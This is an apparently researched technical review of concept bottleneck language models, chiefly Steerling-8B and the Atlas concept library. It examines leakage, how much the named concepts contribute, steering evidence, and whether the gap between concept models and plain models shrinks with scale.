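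Adding unnamed units for missing information does not guarantee that the information stays out of the named concept scores. Mahinpei and colleagues created a task that depended on three independent concepts and named only two of them. The missing concept could be predicted from either named score with an AUC of about 0.75, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Adding an unnamed unit for the third concept lowered this only to about 0.69, and the new unit did not reliably learn the missing concept. Their model was trained without Espinosa Zarlenga's additional loss, which might have helped.

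### Better concepts at the same strictness

Better concepts can also reduce the accuracy lost to a strict bottleneck. On ImageNet, when each model was limited to five concepts per class, LF-CBM's accuracy was 9.4 points below its average over the six settings, while VLG-CBM's was 3.0 points below its own average. On the bird images, the differences were 21.4 points for LF-CBM and 5.6 for VLG-CBM. VLG-CBM's concept scores came from objects that a detector had located in the images, so each score probably carried more information about the concept it was named for, and the model needed fewer concepts.

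For text, Feng and colleagues similarly attribute much of the accuracy gap to missing concepts, which their search is meant to find. They report that their models beat other interpretable methods on text, images and tables, and beat opaque models in some settings. They avoid real-valued scores because of leakage, and their annotator is a language model that doesn't train on the task's labels, so these results are unlikely to come from an encoding like the one for cats and dogs.

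They also prove that, with enough data, the search settles on the set of K concepts that gives a logistic regression the lowest expected log loss, even if the language model's initial suggestions are poor. This does not guarantee that the gap will close. If a patient's risk of returning to hospital depends on 20 separate facts, even the best four concepts will miss most of them.

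## Can a list of concepts cover open-ended text generation?

A list of concepts probably can't cover open-ended text generation on its own. A text generator has to predict every next token, so its list would need to cover anything that could come next in any text. Designers have therefore added unnamed parts to represent what the list leaves out, which makes it hard to tell how much the named concepts contribute to a prediction.

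### Why topics can't supply a name

Suppose a generator computes its next-token probabilities only from k yes/no concepts. The answers can form 2^k patterns, and the prediction layer assigns one set of probabilities to each, so the model can make at most 2^k different predictions. Four concepts allow 16, and twenty allow about a million. That may be enough for sorting articles into 14 classes, but a generator needs a different prediction for nearly every text it might continue.

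Two hospital newsletters might differ only in a surname. One begins "Dr Osei opened the meeting", the other begins "Dr Novak opened the meeting", and both continue "After thanking the nurses, Dr". Anyone who has read the first sentence knows which name comes next. A model that predicts only from concepts such as "hospital", "staff meeting" and "formal tone" has to make the same prediction for both, because those concepts have the same values in each. If 1,000 surnames are equally common in such newsletters, it can at best give each a probability of 0.001, for a loss of ln 1,000 = 6.9 nats. A model that can look back at the first sentence would have almost no loss on that name. If one token in 50 is like this, the average loss rises by 0.14 nats per token. Dates, prices and phone numbers cause the same difficulty.

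A longer list raises the limit quickly. With 17 concepts, every token in a vocabulary of 100,281 could have its own pattern, because 2^17 is 131,072. But each concept would then have to mean something like "the next token has an odd number in the vocabulary", which isn't informative to a reader. With the 33,732 labels that Madsen and colleagues use, the number of possible patterns has more than 10,000 digits, so the limit for a list that long is what the concepts mean. The labels still can't separate Osei from Novak unless a label happens to apply to only one of the newsletters.

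These labels also apply to whole chunks of text, typically around 150 tokens long. A model given only the labels would have to make the same prediction at every position in a chunk. It could learn that fishing passages often contain the word "lure", but not where in a sentence the word belongs.

Real-valued scores that change from token to token avoid both limits, since a single number with enough decimal places can encode a surname. But a "hospital" score that encodes surnames carries information unrelated to hospitals, which is leakage.

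### Unnamed parts as a repair

The usual solution is to add a side channel, as Ismail and co-authors did in their 2024 concept bottleneck generative models. As Madsen and colleagues describe it, the network turns its input x into named concepts c and an unnamed part u, then generates the output y from both (x → (c, u) → y). An extra loss pushes the vectors for u to be perpendicular to those for the named concepts, so that they carry different information. In the newsletter example, the named concepts could make surnames in general likely, and the unnamed part could then supply "Osei".

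Sun and colleagues built a generator of this kind as well as their text classifiers. It has very few named concepts. For AG News, they are just the dataset's four article categories, which are world, sport, business and technology news. Each article belongs to only one category, so correct yes/no answers for these concepts would allow only four predictions for the next token. Unsupervised neurons, which have no assigned meaning, have to supply nearly all the other information the generator needs to predict text.

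Using unsupervised neurons alongside the concepts can undermine control. If the neurons also encoded the kind of article, a user who switched the concept from "sport" to "business" might still get sports news, because the neurons would keep making sports words more likely. Sun and colleagues therefore train the neurons so that a classifier can't recover the concept from them.

Sun and colleagues judge the generator by concept accuracy, steerability and perplexity. Concept accuracy is how often the named concepts identify the text correctly, and steerability is how often turning up a concept produces text of that kind. Perplexity is e raised to the average log loss, so the surnames in the earlier example would increase it by about 15%. They report that the generator performs as well as standard opaque models. They also built a chatbot that detects toxic requests and lets users control its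 responses.

Good perplexity would be weak evidence that the model uses the named concepts, because the unsupervised neurons can encode everything about an article except its category. Steerability is stronger evidence, since turning up a concept only works if the concept influences the text. But four categories are a very small test of whether a list of concepts can cover language in general.

### Building a library of 33,732 concepts

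Madsen and colleagues needed a much longer list. Other researchers had already made a dictionary of 40,000 common words, but single words can't express a topic that takes several sentences to develop. The Atlas system instead derives concepts from the training text, starting with 6.6 million sampled documents:

| Step | Result |
|---|---|
| Split the documents into short passages | 44 million chunks |
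| Have a language model tag every chunk | about 500 million tags |
| Remove repeated tags | about 14 million unique tags |
| Group tags with similar embeddings | 80,000 clusters |
| Discard incoherent clusters | about 63,000 clusters |
| Name the clusters and merge near-duplicates | more than 33,000 concepts |

Mistral-Small-3.1, a model with 24 billion parameters, tagged the text. It was the smallest model that reliably followed the required format, which mattered because a failure rate of only 1% would have spoiled about 440,000 chunks. For each chunk, it filled in several fields, such as topic, purpose and tone, and wrote 10 to 15 tags on average.

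To choose the number of clusters, Madsen and colleagues tried values from 100 to 100,000 and had a language model rate how well the tags in each cluster belonged together. The ratings levelled off between 40,000 and 80,000 clusters. They then discarded about 17,000 of the 80,000 clusters because the tags at the centre, at the edge or in a random sample did not fit together well enough.

A language model gave each remaining cluster a short name and a one-sentence description. Concepts whose descriptions had similar embeddings were then merged over several rounds. The total of 33,732 also includes the labels for tone, demographic groups and AI alignment.

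Merging similar concepts makes the library easier to read, but it removes distinctions that a generator needs. In one example, the tags "missing pet", "missing pet incident" and "missing dog" belong in one cluster. The merged concept makes sense as a topic label, but it can't indicate whether the next word is "dog" or "cat".

The library also has many more concepts for some subjects than for others. Under the Library of Congress classification, 38% belong to science, 15% to technology, 15% to the social sciences and 8% to medicine. Over 3,700 cover analysis, geometry, algebra and other parts of mathematics. Madsen and colleagues attribute the skew to the training corpus, but their sampling may have contributed. They balanced the 6.6 million documents across web text, general academic and reference works, mathematics, code, and questions and answers, whereas a collection of web text and its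 synthetic rephrasings makes up about 84% of the pretraining tokens. The concept list may therefore be more detailed for mathematics than for everyday writing, which is far more common in the pretraining data.

### Do people recognise the concepts?

A language model can write a plausible name for almost any group of tags, so Madsen and colleagues tested the names on people. For each concept they listed the words with the highest lift,

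lift(w, c) = P(w | c) / P(w),

which is how much more common a word w is in chunks labelled with concept c than in chunks overall. A word that makes up 0.01% of all text and 1% of the text about a concept has a lift of 100.

In the first phase, nine people saw only these words for 100 concepts. They wrote a name for each list and rated from 1 to 5 whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They gave 55% of the lists a 4 or 5 and 17% a 1 or 2, and the average rating was 3.52.

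In the second phase, eight people rated how well different names fitted the same words, without knowing where each name came from:

| Source of the name | Average fit, 1 to 5 |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person in the first phase | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar embedding | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the library classification | 2.08 |

Atlas names therefore did at least as well as human-written names, and much better than the names of similar concepts. However, this phase covered only 34 concepts, about one in a thousand. It also tested whether each name fit the labelled text, so it doesn't show that the list is complete or that a model trained on the labels uses each concept as its name suggests.

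### How the concept module works

Steerling-8B is the language model with 8 billion parameters that Guide Labs trained on these labels. It fills in masked tokens in blocks of 64 instead of writing strictly from left to right, but each token is still a choice from the whole vocabulary. For each position, the network computes a hidden state h, a vector of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model passes h straight to its output layer. Madsen and colleagues insert a concept module, which first computes two sets of scores:

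k = σ(f(h)) and u = σ(g(h)).

Here f and g are small networks and σ is the logistic function, which keeps every score between 0 and 1. There are 33,732 scores in k, one for each named concept, and 101,196 in u, one for each unnamed concept. Every concept also has a learned vector as long as h, written Kᵢ for a named concept and Uⱼ for an unnamed one. The module multiplies each vector by its score and adds up the results:

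k̂ = Σ kᵢKᵢ and û = Σ uⱼUⱼ.

The residual is whatever remains of the hidden state:

ε = h − k̂ − û.

The output layer has a vector W_y for each token y. Its dot product with the sum of the three parts gives the token's logit, the score that the model later converts into a probability:

ℓ_y = (k̂ + û + ε) · W_y = k̂ · W_y + û · W_y + ε · W_y.

The named part splits further into one term per concept, kᵢ(Kᵢ · W_y), so a user can see exactly how much the "hospital" concept added to the logit of "nurse".

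Training shapes the three parts with several losses besides the ordinary language modelling loss. The concept loss compares the named scores with Atlas's labels. Since a label gives no position within the chunk, this loss first combines the scores at the chunk's masked positions into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

1 − Π(1 − kₜ).

A score of 0.9 at one position and zero elsewhere gives a combined probability of 0.9, and so does a score of 0.05 at each of 45 positions. The label fits both equally well, so the language modelling loss can partly determine where a score rises. For instance, it could make the "hospital" score rise just before a particular surname.

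To limit such leakage, Madsen and colleagues sometimes replace the predicted scores with the correct labels during training. They also use a reconstruction loss, which trains the unnamed concepts to match what the correctly labelled concepts leave over, and an independence loss, which discourages the named and unnamed parts from carrying the same information. The independence loss detects only linear relationships and changes only the unnamed part.

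### What the exact sum guarantees

The sum is exact because of how the residual is defined. Substituting its definition gives

k̂ + û + ε = k̂ + û + (h − k̂ − û) = h.

The output layer therefore receives the original hidden state, whatever the concepts are. The table shows this with invented vectors of two numbers, where h = (3, 1) and the token "Osei" has the output vector (2, 1). In the second version, nonsense vectors replace the named concepts:

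| Part | Sensible concepts | Logit | Nonsense concepts | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Named | (1, 0) | 2.0 | (−5, 4) | −6.0 |
| Unnamed | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.5 | (1.5, 0.5) | 3.5 |
| Residual | (0.5, 0.5) | 1.5 | (6.5, −3.5) | 9.5 |
| Sum | (3, 1) | 7.0 | (3, 1) | 7.0 |

If the concept module outputs nonsense, the residual compensates for it and the prediction doesn't change. Deleting the module from the finished model wouldn't change the predictions either, though it would remove the ability to edit concepts. The module can still affect what the model learns, because the concept loss changes how the network computes h.

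Madsen and colleagues recognise that the residual could leave the decomposition "algebraically exact but practically vacuous". During training they randomly drop parts of it, at a rate of 10% in pretraining and 30% in a later stage called mid-training, so that the model can't depend on it completely. The reconstruction loss also makes the residual smaller, but it does so by training the unnamed concepts to represent more, so a smaller residual isn't evidence that the named list covers more.

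An earlier design had no residual. *Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes removing the direct path from the hidden state to the output, so that "every prediction must go through concepts". The output layer received only k̂ + û. This constrained predictions, although the unnamed concepts typically far outnumbered the named ones. The residual in Steerling-8B restores a direct path.

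### What removing the residual costs

Madsen and colleagues trained a smaller model, with 1.5 billion parameters excluding embeddings, both with and without the residual. On HellaSwag, a test in which the model chooses the right ending for a passage from four options, accuracy was about 36% with the residual and 31% without it. Guessing would give 25%, so removing the residual eliminated nearly half of the model's gain over guessing. Validation loss was also higher without the residual throughout training. They kept the residual because of this gap and because they did not know how the gap would change in a larger model.

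The small size of the unnamed part may explain much of the loss. To save memory, Madsen and colleagues restricted the unnamed concepts' vectors to combinations of 256 shared vectors, so û could vary in only 256 of the 2,304 directions in the smaller model's hidden state. Without a residual, the named concepts had to supply the other 2,048 directions, and their scores also had to match the labels. The model did much worse in this experiment, which is the closest available test of a mostly named bottleneck for general text.

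It could also explain why Ismail and colleagues found little difference between ordinary models and models with their residual-free design. Their formula gives every unnamed concept its own full vector. With many more vectors than dimensions, the unnamed concepts can together rebuild almost any hidden state, much as enough random concepts can recover an image encoder's output. A concept module without a residual may therefore reduce performance only slightly if it has enough unnamed capacity, but the named concepts then contribute little.

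### How much do the named concepts contribute?

Madsen and colleagues measure "concept contribution" as the share of the logit's total magnitude that doesn't come from the residual:

(|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y|) / (|k̂ · W_y| + |û · W_y| + |ε · W_y|).

In the table above, the sensible concepts give (2 + 3.5) / 7 = 0.79. Steerling-8B scored 0.851 after pretraining, 0.876 after mid-training and 0.893 after instruction tuning.

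These figures include both named and unnamed concepts, so the named ones could supply almost all of the 0.876 or almost none of it. The other published details give only indirect evidence of their share. From mid-training onwards, each prediction uses at most 32 named concepts and 128 unnamed ones. In the smaller model, restricting the unnamed vectors to 256 directions lowered concept contribution from about 0.90 to 0.80, so the unnamed concepts had probably been supplying at least a tenth of the total. Guide Labs has released Steerling-8B, so outside researchers could calculate the named share directly. They could also set the other two parts to zero and measure how well the model predicts text from the named concepts alone.

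The named concepts can have a high share of the contribution without determining the prediction. Suppose the concepts add 8 to the logits of both "Osei" and "Novak", while the residual adds 1 to "Osei" and subtracts 1 from "Novak". Concept contribution is 8/9, or 0.89, for both names. If these are the only two candidates, the model gives "Osei" a probability of 88%. Without the residual, it would give each name 50%. The preference for "Osei" therefore comes entirely from the residual, which accounts for only a ninth of the measured magnitude. This could happen often in text, where a topic makes a group of words likely and some other detail determines which of them is used.

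Naming the unnamed concepts after training can make them less opaque. Guide Labs' *Discovering Human-understandable Concepts in Steerling-8B* (2026) describes doing this by finding the tokens that a concept's vector promotes most. Some of the concepts are easy to recognise, including British spelling, the word "you" in six languages, numbers written as words, and broken Unicode characters. These concern the form of the text. A generator needs such concepts, but a list of topics is likely to miss them.

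On a coherence measure calculated from the model's representations, these discovered concepts typically scored 0.20 to 0.30, compared with 0.35 to 0.45 for the original named ones. A language model rated the two groups about equally clear, but it saw the assigned names along with the top tokens, so fluent names may have influenced its ratings. The human study of Atlas was meant to rule out this effect, but it covered only concepts from the original library.

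### Do the named concepts drive the output?

The forum post *Steerling-8B* raises the concern that the model's training could make it look interpretable without the concepts having any causal effect on its decisions. Its author understands the training to include a loss that aligns the model's activations with labelled concepts. The post calls this an example of "The Most Forbidden Technique", a nickname for training a model on the same signals that people use to inspect it.

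The report by Madsen and colleagues bears on the objection, though it isn't a reply to the post. They distinguish between whether a concept's vector affects the output and whether its name describes what the vector encodes. For example, a vector called "sports" might also encode gender, in which case the name would be incomplete even though the vector does affect the output.

Because each logit is a sum, lowering a concept's score while holding the other parts fixed changes every logit by exactly the amount given by the decomposition. But the nonsense concepts in the earlier table would pass this test too. Removing their contribution of −6 while holding the residual at 9.5 would raise the logit from 7 to 13. The additive sum therefore guarantees that the concepts have a direct causal effect on the logits, but the model may still only look interpretable.

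Steering provides some evidence that the vectors fit their names. Madsen and colleagues added a concept's vector to the hidden state at several layers while the model wrote 128 tokens. A language model then rated from 0 to 2 how clearly the concept appeared and how well the text read. The averages over 72 random concepts were:

| Method | Concept | Quality | Harmonic mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering, after pretraining | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.07 |
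| Concept described in the prompt, after pretraining | 0.91 | 1.59 | 1.16 |
| Steering, after pretraining | 1.07 | 0.97 | 1.02 |
| Steering, after mid-training | 1.25 | 1.06 | 1.15 |

Steering with the vectors clearly can bring their concepts into the text, although it produced worse prose than describing the concept in the prompt. But the experimenters added each vector and set its strength themselves, so the test doesn't show how much the concept influences a prediction without steering.

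After pretraining, about a third of the concepts never became active at any steering strength. Adding the vector for one of these concepts to the hidden state did not raise that concept's score. Madsen and colleagues therefore trained the model to respond to steering, using about 400 million tokens with token-level labels. They used one loss to raise the added concept's score and another to make words typical of that concept more likely. The improvement after this mid-training is thus partly due to practice at the tested task.

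Suppressing a concept can have effects that its name doesn't suggest. Subtracting the contribution of a concept for academic and commercial publishing made unrelated tokens such as "problem" and "breakpoints" more likely, because the concept's vector had been lowering their logits. The suppression method now subtracts a concept's contribution only from the tokens that the concept promotes.

Another experiment on the smaller model further supports the objection. Madsen and colleagues varied how often the correct labels replaced the predicted scores during training. A language model then rated how well the tokens each concept promoted matched the concept's name, on a scale of 1 to 5. The average was about 3.7 when the replacement rate never fell below 50%, and about 2.6 when it fell to zero. But the validation loss and the two benchmark results were practically the same either way, so the model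 didn't need its named concepts to match their names to predict text well. Steerling-8B's rating stayed at about 3.8 when the replacement rate fell to zero in mid-training, perhaps because the vectors had already taken on their meanings during pretraining.

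## Does the gap shrink as models grow?

There is no good evidence yet that the gap shrinks as models grow. In classifiers with label correction, the gap was already within two points for small networks, and it looks about the same for the few larger ones. For text generation, Madsen and colleagues report that adding a concept module reduces performance only slightly, and that the loss does not grow with scale. But their models keep the unnamed parts and the residual, so the comparison doesn't measure how much performance a model would lose by relying on named concepts alone.

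In theory, the gap could widen or narrow as models grow. A larger network can learn to score concepts more accurately, but it can't add concepts missing from the list. If no information leaks, the gap approaches I(Y;X|C) as the baseline and the bottleneck each approach their lowest possible loss. That quantity depends on the texts and the concept list, not on the size of the network.

This loss may not show up in small models, because the gap appears only when the baseline is good enough to use what the concepts leave out. In the newsletter example, a bottleneck without the surname lost 0.14 nats per token compared with a model that could look back and copy it. A network too small to have learned to copy names predicts the surname about equally badly with or without a bottleneck, so its gap is close to zero.

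### Larger classifiers

Sun and colleagues repeated their classification experiments with GPT-2 and with Gemma2-2B, an open model from Google with over two billion parameters. GPT-2 is not a smaller model than RoBERTa, since the basic versions of both have about 125 million parameters. The table gives the gap in percentage points between each fine-tuned network and the bottleneck built on it, after label correction:

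| Dataset | GPT-2 | RoBERTa | Gemma2-2B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST2 (film reviews) | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.16 |
| Yelp (business reviews) | 0.36 | −0.28 | −2.31 |
| AG News | 1.85 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| DBpedia (encyclopedia) | −0.07 | −0.11 | −0.06 |

The bottleneck's 2.31-point lead on Yelp seems to come from a problem with the baseline. Fine-tuned Gemma reached only 96.3% there, while the much smaller GPT-2 and RoBERTa reached 97.6% and 97.8%. Without Yelp, the average gap is 0.33 points for RoBERTa and 0.26 for Gemma. On SST2, the gap shrank from ten test sentences to three, which could easily be due to chance.

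These gaps are also weak evidence about the concepts, because the correction marks each text's class in the training targets. Sun and colleagues' text generator, built on Llama-3-8B, has no named concepts other than the class labels. It still scores 0.54 points lower than a Llama-3-8B classifier fine-tuned for the task on both SST2 and AG News, nearly the same gaps as for the corrected RoBERTa bottleneck.

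The uncorrected gaps would be more informative, but Sun and colleagues report them only for GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The two models' gaps are nearly equal on AG News (5.0 points for both) and DBpedia (0.8 and 0.9). On SST2, GPT-2 has the smaller gap, at 2.9 points compared with 4.5, because its baseline is weaker. The fine-tuned GPT-2 is three points less accurate than the fine-tuned RoBERTa, but the GPT-2 bottleneck is only 1.4 points less accurate than the RoBERTa one. A weak baseline could also make the gap look smaller in any other comparison that starts with small models.

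### Larger annotators

Published differences between annotators are small, although a larger annotator should make fewer mistakes. Benara and colleagues answered their questions about stories with Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, using two prompts for each. All four versions predicted brain activity about equally well, and averaging them helped slightly. On the 54 datasets of yes/no questions, GPT-4 was only slightly more accurate than the other models.

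Shrinking the annotator did little harm either. The distilled RoBERTa has about a sixtieth of Llama-3-8B's parameters, yet using its yes/no answers instead of Llama's lowered the average correlation by only 0.003. For one of the three listeners, the correlation was slightly higher with RoBERTa's answers (0.083) than with Llama's (0.081).

The size of the baseline mattered more. Benara and colleagues also predicted brain activity from the internal vectors of opaque models. The question-based method had an average correlation of 0.116, which was 5% better than BERT's vectors but 7% worse than those of the best of the larger Llama models tested, which had 7, 8 and 70 billion parameters. These percentages imply correlations of about 0.110 for BERT and 0.125 for Llama.

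The shortfall of about 0.009 against Llama is three times the difference between the distilled annotator and the model it copied, so better answers to the same questions are unlikely to close it. Llama's vectors probably contain information that the questions don't cover, although they also give the regression many more inputs.

### Pairs of language models with and without concepts

Training the same language model with and without a concept module at several sizes is the most direct way to find out how the gap changes with size. Ismail and colleagues did this in 2025 for three sizes each of autoregressive models, which write from left to right, and diffusion models, which fill in masked tokens. On five multiple-choice benchmarks, average accuracy was nearly the same with and without the module, especially for the larger models.

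They also plotted the logarithm of the loss against the logarithm of the training compute. The lines for the two versions were essentially parallel, so they described interpretability as a "fixed tax". On such a plot, a constant distance means a constant ratio between the losses, not a constant difference in nats. Even a slightly higher loss can take much more compute to make up, because loss falls so slowly with compute. If loss is proportional to C^−0.06, where C is the compute, a model whose loss is 1% too high needs 18% more compute to close the gap, and one whose loss is 5% too high needs 2.3 times as much compute.

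Madsen and colleagues ran a larger version of this experiment. They fixed several training budgets, measured in floating-point operations (FLOPs), which are individual additions and multiplications, and trained models of four to six sizes within each budget. Training takes roughly 6 FLOPs per parameter per token, so a larger model trains on fewer tokens within the same budget. With 10¹⁹ FLOPs, for example, a model with 100 million parameters can train on about 17 billion tokens, while one with a billion parameters can train on about 1.7 billion.

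For each budget, they fitted a parabola to the losses of the different sizes and took its lowest point as the best loss that the budget can buy. They then fitted a power law through the four lowest points:

best loss = a × C^α.

The exponent α is negative, and a more negative value means that loss falls faster as compute grows. A second formula, fitted to all the models rather than just the lowest points, adds a floor that loss would approach with unlimited parameters P and tokens D:

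loss = floor + A/P^p + B/D^q.

The intervals in the table are 90% confidence intervals:

| Model | Exponent α | Interval | Floor, nats | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoregressive | −0.060 | −0.062 to −0.058 | 1.857 | 1.522 to 1.928 |
| Autoregressive with concepts | −0.070 | −0.072 to −0.067 | 1.193 | 0.490 to 1.587 |
| Diffusion | −0.053 | −0.057 to −0.049 | 2.658 | 1.950 to 2.839 |
| Diffusion with concepts | −0.072 | −0.075 to −0.069 | 1.942 | 0.137 to 2.471 |

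With ten times the compute, loss falls by 13% for the plain autoregressive model and by 15% for the one with concepts. For the diffusion models, it falls by 11% without concepts and 15% with them.

Madsen and colleagues conclude that the module shifts the exponents by a small, fixed offset for each type of model. Because the exponents differ, the ratio between the losses changes as compute grows, so the gap in loss isn't fixed. Taken literally, the fits imply that the concept models' loss falls relative to that of the plain models by 2.3% per tenfold increase in compute for the autoregressive type and by 4.3% for the diffusion type. If a diffusion model with concepts had a loss 5% higher than its plain counterpart at 10¹⁹ FLOPs, the two losses would be equal at about 1.3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and the concept model's loss would be lower beyond that. Madsen and colleagues don't claim that concepts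 improve a model in this way, and they explain the steeper slopes differently.

The experiment can't test whether the offset is fixed, either. Each power law has a single exponent for all four budgets, so the formula assumes a constant difference. The losses themselves would be better evidence, but the paper plots them without listing their values. The two versions also had different budgets:

| | Budgets, in 10¹⁹ FLOPs |
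|---|---|
| Without concepts | 0.6, 1, 3, 10 |
| With concepts | 1, 3, 11, 30.9 |

Only two of the budgets match exactly, and a third nearly does. The paper describes its range as three orders of magnitude, but the largest budget is about 50 times the smallest, and the matched ones span only a factor of ten.

The diffusion results have a further uncertainty because a diffusion model's loss has to be estimated by masking tokens at various rates, whereas an autoregressive model assigns an exact probability to a text. When Madsen and colleagues tried four ways of estimating the loss on the same plain diffusion models, the exponent ranged from −0.071 to −0.039 and the floor from 1.9 to 3.4 nats. The comparison is fair because both models in a pair use the same method. But the alternatives were tried only on models without concepts, so the shift of 0.019 between the two diffusion models might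 be different with another method.

### How large is the concept module?

Madsen and colleagues attribute the steeper slopes to the concept library, which has 33,732 entries in every model, however small. With n named concepts and a hidden state of d numbers, the named part of the module has 2dn parameters, split equally between a d × n table for computing the scores and another for the concept vectors. The unnamed part has m concepts and works through R = 256 intermediate numbers. It has 2dR parameters for converting to and from those numbers, Rm for the scores and Rm for the vectors.

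For Steerling-8B, with d = 4,096 and m = 3n = 101,196, the terms are:

| Term | Parameters |
|---|---|
| 2dn | 276.3 million |
| 2dR | 2.1 million |
| 2Rm | 51.8 million |
| Total | 330.2 million |

That is about 4% of the model's roughly 8.4 billion parameters. The paper's formula for computation per token counts Rm only once, which gives 304 million, presumably because the model uses the vectors of only the few unnamed concepts it selects.

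The module takes up much more of a small model:

| Model without module | Hidden state | Module | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 million | 320 | 73.6 million | 89% |
| 86.5 million | 768 | 104 million | 55% |
| 780 million | 1,792 | 174 million | 18% |
| 5.7 billion | 3,840 | 313 million | 5% |
| Steerling-8B | 4,096 | 330 million | 4% |

With the same compute budget, the smallest models can train on far less data when the concept module is added. By the paper's formulas, the module needs almost twice as much computation per token as the 9.2-million-parameter network it sits on, so the combined model can train on only about a third as many tokens as the network alone. At 5.7 billion parameters, the concept model can train on about 96% as many.

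Madsen and colleagues expect the module's share to fall below 1% in the largest current models. This assumes that the library stays the same size as the model grows. In Steerling-8B, each additional named concept and the three unnamed ones that come with it add 9,728 parameters. A library ten times as large would need 3.3 billion parameters, or 29% of the enlarged model. If Atlas had kept all of its 14 million unique tags as separate concepts, the module would need about 136 billion parameters, many times more than the rest of the model.

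The falling share shows only that running a fixed library takes relatively less compute in a larger model. The library covers no more concepts than it did in a smaller one.

### Why the fitted floors fall

In both pairs, the fitted floor is about 0.7 nats lower with the concept module. But the true floor with concepts must be at least as high as the one without, because an unconstrained model could learn to make the same predictions as a constrained one. The intervals overlap in both pairs, so the fits are consistent with equal floors.

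A handicap that weighs most heavily on small models can produce a lower fitted floor. Suppose that three plain models, each about nine times as large as the last, have losses of 4.00, 3.50 and 3.25 nats. Each step halves the distance that remains, so the floor is 3.00. Now suppose the concept module adds a loss roughly in proportion to its share of the parameters:

| Model without module | Plain loss | Added loss | Loss with concepts |
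|---|---|---|---|
| 9.2 million | 4.00 | 0.18 | 4.18 |
| 86.5 million | 3.50 | 0.11 | 3.61 |
| 780 million | 3.25 | 0.04 | 3.29 |

The concept models' loss falls by 0.57 and then by 0.32, so the second drop is 56% of the first. If the drops keep shrinking at that rate, the loss will fall by another 0.41 and level off at 2.88. This is 0.12 below the fitted floor for the models without concepts, even though the concept models are worse at every size measured. The floor is lower because some of the concept models' improvement comes from the gap narrowing, and the fit extrapolates that improvement to larger models.

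This agrees with Madsen and colleagues' explanation for the steeper exponents. They say the library gives the smallest concept models more parameters than they can use, which raises their losses and makes the curve look steeper. If so, part of the gap does shrink over the range they tested, because the fixed library raises the loss less in larger models. But once the module is only a few percent of the model, this effect is already small, and the rest of the gap could stay constant or grow.

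### Predicting the 8-billion-parameter model

Steerling-8B took 7.6 × 10²² FLOPs to train, about 250 times the largest budget in the small experiments. Madsen and colleagues used the small diffusion models with concepts to predict its loss:

| Prediction | Loss, nats | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Power law without a floor | 2.25 | 0.47 |
| Formula with a floor | 2.61 | 0.11 |
| Measured | 2.72 | |

The power law predicted a loss of 2.25 nats for the large model, much lower than the actual 2.72, which is further evidence that the steep exponent of −0.072 doesn't last. Working backwards from that prediction gives a best loss of about 3.34 nats at the largest of the small budgets. A drop from 3.34 to 2.72 implies an average exponent of about −0.038, roughly half as steep. Some of the slowdown may have other causes, since the large model used a different mix of training data and, for most of its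 training, a different masking schedule.

The formula with a floor did better, even though its floor is too uncertain to interpret. An error of 0.11 nats corresponds to a perplexity about 12% higher than predicted, which is reasonable for such a long extrapolation.

But predicting the concept model's loss accurately doesn't measure its gap from a plain model. Madsen and colleagues did not train a plain 8-billion-parameter diffusion model on the same data, so there is no baseline to subtract. The formula would have predicted Steerling-8B's loss just as well whether a matching plain model had reached 2.70 or 2.40. One could extrapolate the plain models too and compare the two predictions, but with errors of around 0.11 nats in each, a gap of a few hundredths would be too small to detect.

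Some problems also appeared only in the full run. In tests on models with 1.5 billion parameters, a schedule that masked more and more of the text during training gave very slightly lower loss. In the full run, Madsen and colleagues blamed the same schedule for a decline in knowledge and reasoning in the second half. The named and unnamed parts also began to overlap late in the run, which had not happened in the small tests.

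Even a comparison with a plain twin would not show how well named concepts scale, because the residual lets predictions bypass them. The pairs measure only what a model loses to the additional training objectives and the computing used by the module. Madsen and colleagues tested a model without the residual at only one size, so their result can't show whether the large loss of accuracy would shrink in a bigger model.

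### Do the concepts improve with size?

Guide Labs' *Interpretability Has Scaling Laws* (2026) argues from the same experiments that larger models do make better use of their named concepts. The concept loss, the independence loss and concept contribution all improved with compute in both types of model, as did alignment, the rating of how well the tokens that a concept promotes fit its name.

Compute alone explained between 49% and 75% of the variation among the small models. Treating parameters and tokens separately raised this to between 62% and 94%, because the two had different effects. At the same compute budget, models with more parameters detected concepts better and kept the named and unnamed parts more distinct, while models trained on more tokens had better-fitting names. No single split of the budget between parameters and tokens is therefore best for all four measurements.

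Both versions of the fit also gave predictions for Steerling-8B:

| Measurement | Predicted from compute | Predicted from parameters and tokens | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept loss (lower is better) | 0.002 | 0.002 | 0.002 |
| Independence loss (lower is better) | 2.16 | 0.62 | 1.55 |
| Concept contribution (higher is better) | 0.915 | 0.844 | 0.876 |
| Alignment (higher is better) | 3.87 | 3.97 | 3.77 |

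Guide Labs reports that the independence loss turned out better than predicted, but this is true only of the prediction from compute. The fit with parameters and tokens explained the small models much better (94% of the variation compared with 75%), and the measured overlap was two and a half times what that fit predicted. The measured values also come from after mid-training, by which point Madsen and colleagues had changed the independence loss to reduce this overlap. At the end of pretraining, the overlap was 1.91.

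The independence loss also depends heavily on the training procedure. In the small diffusion models, it fell by a factor of three to ten during the last phase of training, when the learning rate dropped to zero and the models began to use only their own concept scores, and only the strongest of those. Because such changes can outweigh the trend with model size, the trend is weak evidence about the effect of size.

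The concept loss is also hard to interpret, because it averages over all 33,732 concepts, nearly all of which are absent from any given chunk. If a chunk has eight labels, a model that ignored the text and gave every concept a probability of 8/33,732 would have a loss of about 0.0022. With five labels and a probability of 5/33,732, the loss would be about 0.0015. Steerling-8B's loss of 0.002, rounded to three decimals, is therefore too coarse to show how well it detects concepts.

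In the 2025 experiments, Ismail and colleagues used a more informative measure, the AUC, the probability that a passage containing a concept scores higher for that concept than a passage without it. The AUC stayed flat across their three model sizes, as did the share of probability on each concept's ten most strongly promoted tokens. Only the separation between the parts improved. The two experiments differed somewhat in design, but the flat AUC suggests that the falling concept loss may reflect better-calibrated probabilities more than better detection.

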